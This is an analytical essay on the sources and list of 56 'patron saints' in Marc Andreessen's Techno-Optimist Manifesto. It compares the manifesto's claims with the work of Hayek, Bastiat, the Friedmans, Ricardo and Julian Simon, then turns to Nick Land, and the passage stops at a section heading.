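# The sources and "patron saints" of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

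## The manifesto and its list of 56 names

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, co-founded Netscape, and is now a general partner at the technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The essay appeared on 16 October 2023 on the firm's website and on Andreessen's Substack newsletter, and the magazine Fortune (2023) put it at 5,200 words in 15 parts. Andreessen (2023) treats economic growth as the source of everything good. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can keep it going for ever, because rich countries are losing population and resources have limits. He considers free markets the best way to organise a technological economy. In his view, markets and technology together form a machine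 that feeds on its own output, with artificial intelligence and cheap energy as its main inputs, so anything that slows the machine does harm. His enemies include central planning, "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology must be proven harmless before anyone may use it.

The political scientist Henry Farrell counts 113 uses of "We believe" in the manifesto, which he calls an "apostolic credo" (*The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, 2023). The religious language continues in the last of its 15 parts, a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". Andreessen offers the list in place of notes and citations, and promises that whoever reads the work of those on it will become a techno-optimist too.

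The list is a poor substitute for notes. It gives no titles or page numbers, so readers cannot trace a claim to its source, and at least one name is ambiguous. "William Lewis" may be the former McKinsey consultant who wrote *The Power of Productivity*, or the Nobel laureate usually known as Arthur Lewis. Without notes, errors also go uncaught. The manifesto says Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, but Andreessen gives the date as 1980 in an interview that the policy writer James Pethokoukis published in November 2023 as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* takes the list as a sign that Andreessen has no interest in evidence. That goes too far, since several of the names stand for large bodies of evidence, though readers have to find it themselves.

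### Who is on the list

Three of the 56 entries are Twitter accounts and one, John Galt, is a character in a novel. The other 52 are real people. Andreessen names 19 of the 56 in the essay, though he names the policy analyst Marian Tupy only in an epigraph. He also paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti without naming him. The other 36 entries, nearly two thirds, appear only in the list. The table below groups the entries loosely, and several people could fit in more than one row.

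| Group | Named or paraphrased in the essay | In the list only |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, Austrian and other free-market economists | Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman, David Friedman, Julian Simon, Thomas Sowell | Frédéric Bastiat, Ludwig von Mises, Israel Kirzner, Joseph Schumpeter |
| Writers on growth, development and innovation | Paul Collier, William Nordhaus, Brad DeLong, Marian Tupy | Joel Mokyr, Deirdre McCloskey, Paul Romer, William Lewis, Calestous Juma, Dambisa Moyo, Johan Norberg, Matt Ridley, Elting Morison, Clayton Christensen |
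| Scientists and technologists | Richard Feynman, David Deutsch, Buckminster Fuller, Ray Kurzweil | Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Doug Engelbart, Stephen Wolfram |
| The circle around *WIRED* magazine | none | Louis Rossetto, Kevin Kelly, Stewart Brand, George Gilder |
| Libertarian writers, and one hero | none | Isabel Paterson, Rose Wilder Lane, Virginia Postrel, John Galt |
| Theorists and critics of elites | none | James Burnham, Vilfredo Pareto, Martin Gurri |
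| Accelerationists and online allies | Nick Land | @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @PessimistsArc |
| Other philosophers, historians and artists | Friedrich Nietzsche, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, James Carse, Andy Warhol | Bertrand Russell, Frederick Jackson Turner, Paul Johnson, Neven Sesardic |

The manifesto draws most visibly on the economists. It makes no visible use of the *WIRED* circle, which is odd because the media scholar David Karpf, in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, hears their ideas throughout the essay. Rossetto, who co-founded the magazine, insisted in its early days that governments and the press clung to power by scaring people away from the internet, and as late as 2018 he called for "militant optimism". Kelly and Brand expressed similar views through the 1990s. Andreessen partly confirms this influence. He told Pethokoukis that he was writing things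 that sound radical now but were "totally conventional and normie 30 years ago".

Some of the names fit badly. Andreessen quotes Warhol, the strangest-looking choice, as saying that the President and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and extends the point to the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. Russell's inclusion is much harder to explain. In *Icarus* (1924) the British philosopher feared that science would serve the power of ruling groups before it served human happiness. In "In Praise of Idleness" (1932) he wanted a four-hour working day, whereas Andreessen holds that man "was meant to be useful". And in 1955 Russell and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons might put an end to the human race, whereas Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign". Perhaps Russell is there as a logician or a free-thinker. DeLong, a Berkeley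 economist who served in the Clinton Treasury, fits badly for a different reason, which is that Andreessen uses his phrase without the argument behind it.

Postrel, who wrote *The Future and Its Enemies* and is one of the listed patron saints, reposted the manifesto and later described manifestos as a genre "more vigorous than rigorous". She added that she had considered taking issue with Marinetti's inclusion, but she did not object to her own.

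### Quotation, argument and allegiance

A name on the list can mean that Andreessen quotes the person, uses their argument without saying so, or only wants to be associated with them.

Some names on the list are easy to connect to the text because the manifesto quotes or cites them. It quotes Smith's passage on the butcher, brewer and baker in full. Andreessen bases his claim that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio" on Nordhaus's estimate that creators of technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. But the manifesto also refers with approval to the novelist Walker Percy, Thomas Edison, the economist Nicholas Stern, the actress Carrie Fisher, Nixon and the Atomic Energy Commissioner Thomas Murray, none of whom is on the list.

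Sources are harder to identify where the manifesto makes an argument without naming anyone. Andreessen writes that the physical frontier on Earth is closed and the technological frontier "wide open". This sounds like Turner, the historian who argued in 1893 that the frontier had formed the American character and was now gone, though Turner's name appears only in the list. Brand is a similar case. StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026) is a transcript of a 2023 podcast in which Andreessen discusses the essay with his business partner. There he points to Brand as an environmentalist who has looked dispassionately at nuclear power, which is a large part of the manifesto's section on energy. He also credits the author Rob Henderson with the idea of "luxury beliefs", a phrase he uses in the manifesto against the "ivory tower". Henderson is named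 in neither the text nor the list, so the list leaves out at least one person whose ideas Andreessen used.

Burnham and Pareto probably belong here too. Pareto, an Italian economist and sociologist, held that a minority always governs and that history is a circulation of elites, in which a ruling group loses its vigour, stops admitting talent from below and gives way to another. Burnham, an American who had left Trotskyism, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that power was passing from the owners of capital to the managers and officials who run firms and states. Two years later, in *The Machiavellians*, he explained Pareto's ideas with approval. Neither man appears in the body of the manifesto, but Andreessen's enemies include institutions that were vital in their youth and are now "compromised and corroded and collapsing", which is very close to Pareto's decaying elite. They also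 include credentialed experts, "unelected, and unaccountable", who resemble Burnham's managers. In the interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen says explicitly that his target is elite culture. He thinks that the public likes technology well enough, but that elites set policy, decide what is in the media and can get people fired.

Pareto, though, meant the theory to cover every elite, including rising ones, and he regarded their claims to speak for everybody as rationalisations. The same criticism could readily be applied to a venture capitalist who believes that technology will make everyone rich. Karpf makes much the same point without using Pareto when he objects that the most powerful people in the world are already optimists.

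Some names on the list signal allegiance, most plainly John Galt, the inventor in Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) who leads the productive members of society out on strike. There is nothing of his to read except the novel, and Rand herself is not on the list. Paterson and Lane, two libertarian writers of the 1940s, have no distinct influence on the manifesto's text, but by naming them Andreessen signals to libertarian readers that he is on their side.

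### Bastiat and the charge of murder

Bastiat also appears only in the list, but he is an important inclusion. He was a French economist and pamphleteer whose essay "What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen" (1850) opens with a boy who breaks a shopkeeper's window. The shopkeeper pays a glazier six francs to replace it, and bystanders console him by saying that breakages are good for trade. They see the glazier earn six francs but not the shoes that the shopkeeper would have bought with the money. The shoemaker loses what the glazier gains, and the shopkeeper has lost the value of a window. Bastiat applied the same lesson to taxes, subsidies and public works, which have visible benefits and hidden costs.

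Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He gives no argument for this in the manifesto. Pethokoukis, a friendly interviewer who had yet to find a word in it to disagree with, asked him to defend the line, and the defence was Bastiat. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. When a society holds back a technology, it loses benefits that nobody sees.
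2. Those losses are opportunity costs, and they matter as much as costs that everyone can see.
3. Nuclear power shows how large they can be. American regulators approved no new plant for 40 years, by Andreessen's account, and millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other biomass in their own homes, for want of modern energy.
4. AI would speed up medicine, so holding it back costs lives.
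5. Those deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as deaths by shooting.

The first two steps apply Bastiat's reasoning soundly. The third has a gap, because most people who burn wood indoors live in poor countries, far from any reactor the US government might have approved. In the podcast with Horowitz, according to StationLM's transcript, Andreessen fills this gap by suggesting that Western companies would have taken nuclear power to the rest of the world. That may be true, but it is a guess, and the fourth step is a forecast.

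The step from there to murder is the weak one. Bastiat compares sums of money and concludes that an unseen loss is as large as a seen one. Whether a death is murder depends on what somebody did, knew and intended. The shoemaker in the parable is six francs poorer, but nobody has robbed him. Similarly, a death for lack of a medicine can be as great a loss as a death by gunshot, even though nobody killed the patient. Some moral philosophers deny that killing is worse in itself than letting die, and Andreessen could join them. But then everyone who might have saved a life and spent the money on something else would be guilty too, including investors who backed anything less useful than medicine.

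Current Affairs cites an estimate that universal healthcare and public health measures could prevent 15.6 million deaths a year. It argues that, by Andreessen's logic, these deaths are mass murder by markets, because markets allocate goods by ability to pay. This seems a decisive objection to his use of the word "murder". The magazine also objects that deaths from slower AI are merely speculative. That argument is weaker, because unseen losses are always speculative, and Bastiat's point was that they are still real.

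As Bastiat would have noticed, the accidents that safety rules prevent are also unseen. Nobody can point to the people who are alive because a regulator delayed a bad product, but a full account would have to include them. Andreessen grants in the same interview that "all new technologies bring risks", but he leaves these people out. Karpf adds that technology has a direction as well as a speed, and that AI turns out differently if the largest payoffs are in military uses than if they are in laboratory science. If a government slows one use and speeds up another, it is unclear what "deceleration" refers to, let alone how many deaths it has caused. The defensible part of the argument is that delay can cause deaths and that regulators should count them, which many of Andreessen's opponents would accept.

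### Sowell, DeLong and the charge of utopianism

Andreessen also denies being a utopian, but readers have disagreed about whether to believe him. The journalist David Meyer (2023) called the manifesto utopian in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, while Yuval Levin (2024) found it "(mostly) resistant to utopian temptations" in *For Whom Shall We Build?*. When Pethokoukis raised the matter, Andreessen cited two of his patron saints in his defense.

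One name on the list is Thomas Sowell, the American economist, who argued in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) that many political quarrels come from two views of human nature. In the constrained vision, people are flawed and will stay that way, so institutions such as markets, law and custom have to work with them as they are, and every gain involves a trade-off. In the unconstrained vision, reason and good will can overcome those flaws, and it makes sense to give power to the wise. Andreessen claims the constrained vision for himself. His account of the unconstrained vision is much cruder than Sowell's. He described it to Pethokoukis as the dream of a world after "the revolution", with capitalism gone and a global government in charge, whereas Sowell treated Marxism as a hybrid of the two visions.

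The manifesto partly fits the constrained vision it claims. Sowell's constraint applies to human nature, not to output, so someone can believe that human nature can't be improved and still expect people to become very rich. Andreessen can therefore think a planet of 50 billion people quite possible without contradicting Sowell. But he also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, whereas Sowell's constrained thinkers expect trade-offs. He lists "blind deference to tradition" among his enemies, although respect for inherited custom is central to the constrained vision as Sowell found it in Edmund Burke. Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", he calls for "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves", which is hard to reconcile with taking people as they are.

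The other saint is DeLong, from whom Andreessen takes "slouching toward Utopia". Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he wants a better world, not a perfect one, and that flawed people, including technologists, can get there by small changes at the margin. DeLong's *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022) is a history of the "long twentieth century", from 1870 to 2010. The blogger Venkatesh Rao, in *Book Review*, calls it a "brave attempt" at a new grand narrative. It is much sadder than Andreessen's gloss. In DeLong's account, the research laboratory, the modern corporation and global trade made humanity richer after 1870 than earlier ages could have imagined, yet utopia failed to arrive. Markets protect property rights, but people believe they have other rights too, and governments balanced the two for only a few decades after the Second World War. Andreessen turns DeLong's lament about how little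 people made of their wealth into a recommendation for gradual improvement. Karpf infers that Andreessen "obviously has not actually read" the book, but Andreessen did tell Pethokoukis that he disagrees with DeLong on some things, and he may simply have liked the title.

When Pethokoukis quoted a critic who had called the manifesto a "hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics", Andreessen replied that he would "plead guilty to hodgepodge" but not to the rest. He added that Democrats of the Clinton and Gore years would have been fine with much of the manifesto. He said he had "amped up the feeling" for a 22-year-old reader deciding whether to join the government or a big company, or to rent a garage with some friends and start the next Google.

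## Markets, knowledge and population: Hayek, the Friedmans and Simon

Andreessen denied that his economics was bad, and one way to test that denial is to compare the manifesto with the economists he borrows from. He relies most on Friedrich Hayek for the case against planning, on Milton Friedman for the belief that jobs will never run out, and on Julian Simon for the belief that the Earth has too few people. Each economist's original argument is stronger than the manifesto's version, mostly because he claimed less.

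### Hayek and the price of tin

Hayek, an Austrian economist who taught in London in the 1930s and 1940s, spent much of that time arguing with socialists who thought a planning board could run an economy as well as markets do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that if one mind knew every resource and everybody's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic, but he argued that no mind ever does. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is "of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know these things, often only for a short while. They can't pass it all on to a planning board, because the board works from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences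 may be what matters for a decision.

But the people on the spot know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. Suppose that a source of tin disappears, or that somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers don't need to know which happened. They see that tin costs more, so they use less of it or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes more expensive too, and its users also economise. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek called this a "marvel", but admitted that the adjustments are never perfect.

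Andreessen gets the core of Hayek's argument right. He writes that prices encode information about supply and demand, and that no central planner could cope with the complexity of production. He also says he believes in "local knowledge", though the economics site Econlib points out that the phrase comes from Hayek's followers, not Hayek. But he exaggerates when he writes that the center "knows nothing". Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he thought that choosing them would be hard and that science was only a small part of the knowledge an economy needs. His concession is still awkward for a manifesto that counts the "credentialed expert worldview" among its enemies.

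### Safety rules and the Precautionary Principle

Hayek is a more awkward source for Andreessen's views on safety than for his views on planning boards. A planning board decides how much tin to produce and who gets it, while someone who writes a safety rule for tin smelters decides neither. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that controls on prices and quantities destroy the information that prices carry. He thought restrictions on methods of production need not do so, as long as they bind all producers equally and are not an indirect way to control prices. His examples include bans on poisonous substances, compulsory precautions in their use and limits on working hours. He wrote that the only question about such rules is whether their benefits exceed their costs.

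Hayek went further where the harm falls on outsiders, and thought that direct regulation had to stand in for the price mechanism there. Smoke from a factory hurts neighbours who are not party to any sale, so the price of the factory's goods leaves out their losses. In the tin example, buyers learn from the price that tin has become scarce, but they learn nothing from it about the smelter's fumes unless its owner has to pay for the damage.

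Hayek's ideas still support a case against the Precautionary Principle. A rule that demands proof of harmlessness and ignores a technology's possible benefits fails his own test of weighing benefits against costs. A regulator who judges a technology in advance also faces something like the knowledge problem, since people discover many uses of a new tool only once they have it. Makovi's *The Freedom of the Prices* connects Hayek's theory of prices to his idea of the rule of law and draws implications for modern command-and-control regulation. Hayek valued general rules because they help unknown people in circumstances that nobody can foresee. By that standard, a published rule that applies to every manufacturer is easier to defend than an agency that approves products one by one at its own discretion.

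This argument should worry some regulators, but it doesn't count against "risk management" or "tech ethics", which Andreessen also condemns. A company that decides for itself to test a product for longer is using the knowledge of the people on the spot, as Hayek recommended.

### The religion of the engineers

Farrell objects instead that Hayek spent years attacking people who sounded like Andreessen. These were the followers of the early nineteenth-century French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, and they hoped to rebuild society on engineering principles. Hayek called their creed the "religion of the engineers". Farrell borrows Hayek's quotation from one of their journals, about humanity's destiny to "exploit and modify external nature to its greatest advantage", and compares it with Andreessen's "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." He grants that the Saint-Simonians glorified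 the state while Andreessen glorifies markets, but he thinks the similarities matter just as much. In his view, both use a magnificent future to dismiss present disagreements, and both treat anyone who resists a small, self-appointed elite as an enemy of progress.

Andreessen can fairly answer part of this by saying that Hayek objected to the Saint-Simonians because they wanted to direct society from above, whereas he wants markets to be free of direction. But that answer doesn't cover his accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In 1945 Hayek used the phrase "conscious direction" for what he opposed. He admired prices because they let people pursue their own ends without anyone setting a goal for them, and some of those people may prefer slower technological development.

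Hayek's ideas also partly fit the new religion. Farrell credits the political theorist Corey Robin with noticing that Hayek gave rich elites a large role in guiding progress, even in a system that looks decentralised, a view that suits a venture capitalist very well.

### Milton Friedman and unlimited wants

Andreessen cites Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist and Nobel laureate, for a single "observation", that human wants and needs are infinite. He infers that demand is infinite too, and that "job growth can continue forever".

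The observation is hard to trace. Andreessen (2014) credited it to Friedman in a series of tweets about robots and jobs, and again that year in a Financial Times column that Sandwichman quotes and attacks in *Supply Creates Its Own Demon*. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen put the line in quotation marks and changed "infinite" to "endless", as the quotation page Glasp's *Marc Andreessen* shows. None of these passages names a book or lecture. Neither does IEET's *How many Marxists does it take to screw in a light bulb?*, which gives a longer version about new industries and new professions. Friedman may well have said something similar, but the idea was common. An article on automation from FEE, the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, lists "Man's wants are unlimited" as a basic principle without crediting Friedman. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*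 (1890) describes human wants as "countless in number" but generally "capable of being satisfied".

Friedman's view of work is easier to document, and it differs from Andreessen's. *Free to Choose* (1980), which he wrote with his wife Rose, describes work as mostly "the price we pay to get the things we want", as quoted on the site Creatosaurus. The Hoover Institution retells a story in which Friedman visits a canal project in Asia and asks why the workers have shovels and no machines. An official explains that shovels create more jobs, and Friedman replies, "Then why not use spoons instead of shovels?" The story may be apocryphal, but it illustrates his view that jobs are a means to goods, whereas Andreessen thinks they also make people useful and proud.

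The argument that unlimited wants create jobs has two gaps. People add to demand only if they can pay for what they want. And even unlimited demand creates jobs only if people, rather than machines, do the work of meeting it. The economist Wassily Leontief made the second point in the 1980s by comparing workers to horses. Americans wanted far more transport in 1960 than in 1915, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million to about 3 million over the same period. Andreessen saw the second gap in 2014, when he wrote that a doubter could believe either that new wants would not appear or that "It won't matter that there are new wants and needs". He leaves the second possibility out of the manifesto.

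His best reply is historical. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, an excerpt from a 1965 lecture, cites a mathematician who predicted in 1949 that automation would bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair". Civilian employment in the United States then rose from 59 million to 63 million by 1955. David George, a partner at Andreessen's firm, updated the argument in May 2026. He pointed out that after the spreadsheet arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*).

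These examples show that people found new work when machines took over some tasks, but not what happens when a machine can also learn the new work. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, argues that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds, labor "becomes optional for the economy". Some human work might remain even then, because people may want certain things, such as nursing or live music, from other people. The investor Joe Lonsdale points to John Maynard Keynes's distinction between needs that everyone can satisfy and the desire to feel superior to others, which has no limit. That desire might support a good deal of human work, though Andreessen doesn't make this argument.

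The employment studies that Lichtenberg cites mostly support him. In an Atlanta Fed paper, over 90% of firms saw no effect from AI in three years, although Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment since late 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. But AI models are already good at some office work. On OpenAI's GDPval, a test of complex workplace tasks, expert judges preferred the newest models' answers 83% of the time.

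### Comparative advantage and the wage

Andreessen's second argument that employment will stay high doesn't depend on people being better than machines at anything. It rests on comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. In Ricardo's example, a unit of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a unit of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at both, but the labour it uses to make a unit of cloth could have produced 1.125 units of wine, compared with only 0.83 in England. Both countries therefore gain if Portugal makes wine and buys English cloth. Andreessen concludes that in a properly free market comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

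He may be right about employment, but the principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 letters or teach 100 lessons in an hour, and a person can write one letter or teach one lesson. Each lesson the machine teaches means ten fewer letters, while each lesson the person teaches means only one fewer, so the person should teach. But nobody will pay the person more for a lesson than the machine's lesson costs. If an hour of machine time costs $5,000, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If it costs $1, the person still has a job but earns at most one cent an hour.

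FEE is more candid about wages in an older free-market version of the argument. It says the world has an infinite amount of work to be done and involuntary unemployment is "inconceivable", provided that nobody controls wages. That means wages must be free to fall as far as they need to. Andreessen believes that technology raises wages because it increases the marginal productivity of workers, meaning the value that one more worker adds. That is true of a tool that makes workers better at their jobs, but a machine that replaces them can raise output per worker while reducing the value that one more worker adds.

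Much therefore depends on whether machine time stays expensive. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argued that it could, because computing power is limited and its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks. This is the best defence of Andreessen's position, but Andreessen undermines it by hoping to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He could answer that goods would become nearly free too, so a cent would buy a lot. This is plausible for manufactured goods, but less so for land and energy, which the owners of the machines would also be bidding for.

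In the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, Ricardo added a chapter on machinery, withdrawing his earlier view and writing that replacing labour with machines "is often very injurious" to labourers. Workers can lose even when society as a whole does not, since the income can go to whoever owns the machines. The technologist Alex Payne raised this objection in a 2014 reply to Andreessen, arguing that using a robot will never pay as well as owning one. Mother Jones' *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* discusses his reply. Gizmodo reports that Andreessen has since speculated that his own trade, venture capital, may be "quite literally timeless" when AI does other work, which is an odd exception to make if comparative advantage protects everyone.

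If wages did collapse, people would need another source of income. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income is too low to be taxed. In his example, someone with a $600 allowance, a 50% rate and no income would receive $300. Unlike a universal basic income, the payment shrinks as earnings rise, but both policies guarantee everyone a minimum income whether or not they work. Andreessen thinks a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", but he never mentions that Friedman, one of his patron saints, proposed something similar.

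### David Friedman's three motives

The other Friedman on the list is Milton's son David, an economist and anarcho-capitalist who would leave even courts and police to the market. Andreessen credits him with saying that people only do things for others for love, money or force. Andreessen argues that love doesn't scale and force has failed, so "Let's stick with money." In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), David Friedman gives the three ways of getting another person's help as love, trade and force. "Trade" is the better word because it also covers favours and barter.

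Current Affairs objects that people often act out of a sense of fairness, which is on neither list. Volunteers who have never met maintain a good deal of the software that Silicon Valley runs on, which weakens a possible reply from David Friedman that fairness is weak among strangers. Andreessen also departs from Friedman without saying so. He wants wealth from markets to pay for national defense and social welfare programs, but governments collect that money through taxes, which Friedman would count as force.

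### Simon, Ehrlich and five metals

Julian Simon, an American economist who died in 1998, was more optimistic about growth than either Friedman. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that natural resources are not finite in any sense that matters to an economy. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity or a telephone call, and there are many ways to do that. When a material runs short its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses it more efficiently or invents a substitute. Simon liked the example of ivory billiard balls. A shortage of ivory in the nineteenth century led to a prize for a replacement, and the search helped to produce celluloid, an early plastic. In his view, this left people better off than if ivory had never been scarce. Because such solutions come from human minds, he called people the ultimate resource, and he argued that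 more people bring more shortages at first but more ideas later.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), thought this absurd, and in 1980 Simon offered him a bet. Ehrlich could pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away. He and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. They put $200 on each metal, $1,000 in all. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

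Simon's mechanism explains some of that result. Glass fibre took over telephone traffic from copper, for instance, and drink cans were increasingly made of aluminium. But an international cartel of governments had also been holding up the price of tin, one of the metals that fell furthest, and in 1985 the cartel ran out of money. The starting date helped Simon too, because commodity prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks.

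Later researchers therefore ran the bet again over other periods:

| Study | Periods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, *Luck or Skill?* (2010) | Ten-year periods from 1900, prices adjusted for inflation | Ehrlich wins more than 60% |
| The investor Jeremy Grantham (2011) | 1980 to 2011 | Ehrlich wins on four of the five metals |
| Pooley and Tupy, *Luck or Insight?* (2020) | Ten-year periods from 1900, prices measured in hours of work | Simon wins about 70% |

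The first and last studies disagree mainly about which measure to use. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who is himself one of the patron saints, divide the price of a metal by the hourly wage. Wages rose a great deal over the century, so metals became easier to afford even in decades when their real price went up. This is a reasonable way to test Simon's claim that people grow richer faster than materials grow scarce, but it is a poor measure of scarcity itself, because a metal looks more abundant whenever wages rise for an unrelated reason. Simon was lucky to win the original wager, which had narrower terms.

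Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature and the fish catch per person. Simon declined, saying that he would bet on human welfare but not on physical conditions. His refusal shows a limit of his argument. When tin runs short, its price rises and people can get rich by solving the shortage. But nobody owns the atmosphere or can charge for its use, so no price rises as carbon dioxide builds up in it. Hayek's example of factory smoke involves the same problem on a smaller scale.

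### Fifty billion people

Andreessen adopts Simon's idea that more people mean more ideas, and writes that the global population can "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more", even before anyone settles another planet. Current Affairs complains that he offers no proof that the Earth could sustain so many, and Simon's work doesn't supply any. Simon gave reasons to distrust any fixed ceiling on population, but they don't show that six times today's population would be easy to reach. In *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* (1995), the biologist Joel Cohen collected past estimates of the Earth's capacity, which ran from under 1 billion to over 1,000 billion, with more than half between 4 and 16 billion. Andreessen is also not consistent in following Simon, since he writes elsewhere in the manifesto that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits, both real and political".

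The energy he wants for all these people would exceed a physical limit that prices can't change. Americans use a little over 9 kilowatts each, counting all forms of energy, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Fifty billion people using energy at that rate would release heat equal to about 0.4% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, which might be manageable. But Andreessen also wants to multiply everyone's energy use by 1,000. The waste heat would then be about four times the absorbed sunlight, and the oceans would boil. Either most of that energy use would have to happen off the planet, or he would have to give up the population figure or the thousandfold increase.

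A more immediate problem is that people may not want more children. Andreessen believes that material abundance "ultimately means more people", but he also notes that developed societies, which are the most abundant, are losing population. Noah Smith, who endorsed the manifesto, observes in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that people have chosen smaller families as technology has advanced, and that world population will probably shrink before long. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Simon knew that fertility tends to fall as countries grow rich, and he thought couples should decide for themselves how many children to have.

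Smith accepts that choice, but it ought to trouble anyone who relies on Simon for future growth. New discoveries have become more expensive, as Noahpinion also notes, so a shrinking population might produce too few of them. Smith's remedy is more spending on research, much of it by governments, because inventors capture only a small part of the value they create, so markets invest too little in invention. Andreessen's remedy is artificial intelligence, which he calls a "universal problem solver". If he is right, ideas no longer depend on the number of people, and the economic case for 50 billion of them largely disappears. Simon also wanted more people because he thought it good for them to be alive.

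## Techno-capital: Nick Land and the online accelerationists

Julian Simon hoped for many more people, but Nick Land, whom Andreessen credits with the idea of a "techno-capital machine", wrote in the 1990s that humanity was nearing its end.

Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. There he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students, artists and philosophers who mixed French theory with science fiction, rave music and the occult. He took a lot of amphetamines, left academia, had a breakdown and resurfaced in Shanghai as a journalist and travel-guide editor. The idea that Andreessen borrows appears in two essays collected in Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown", which Land gave as a talk at Warwick in 1994. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*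 (2026), which reprints a New Yorker profile, reports that most of the audience for the talk had been at a rave the night before and that few understood him.

### An invasion from the future

Land's account of capitalism starts from positive feedback, which drives a system further and further from where it started. A thermostat uses negative feedback instead, turning the heating off when a room gets too warm so that the temperature falls back. Hayek's price system corrects a shortage of tin in much the same way. In Land's account, markets reward better technology, better technology makes markets bigger and faster, and bigger markets pay for still better technology. He treats all this as one process, which he calls "technocapital".

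In his account, people are parts of the process and don't direct it. He compares the desire for more money to an addiction, which feels personal but comes from outside the person. His example is a capitalist trying to double $10 billion, whom he calls a "servo-mechanism", a device that turns a control signal into movement. This unflattering description would also apply to venture capitalists such as Andreessen.

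The best-known sentence in "Machinic Desire" describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The invader has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. It's hard to tell how literally Land means this. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, finds a near-mystical belief in "retro-causality", in which the future acts on the past. A tamer reading is that anyone looking back from the end of a process can see every earlier step as preparation for it, even if nobody planned it that way. On this reading, people who were only trying to make a living built the merchant businesses, factories and computers that became stages in the construction of machine intelligence.

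"Meltdown" tells the same story more briefly. Land writes that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment", and that man is "something for it to overcome: a problem, drag". He concludes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

"Meltdown" even gives a timetable of ten dates, starting with 1500, 1756 and 1884 and ending with 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before it, shrinking from 256 years to one. If the gaps kept halving forever, they would add up to 512 years, so the dates would approach 2012 but never pass it. Admirers could point out that AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, won its famous contest in 2012, but humans survived that year. Land was writing something between philosophy and science fiction, and nobody should treat him as a forecaster, though his idea that markets would "learn to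 manufacture intelligence" has held up much better than his dates.

### "It serves us"

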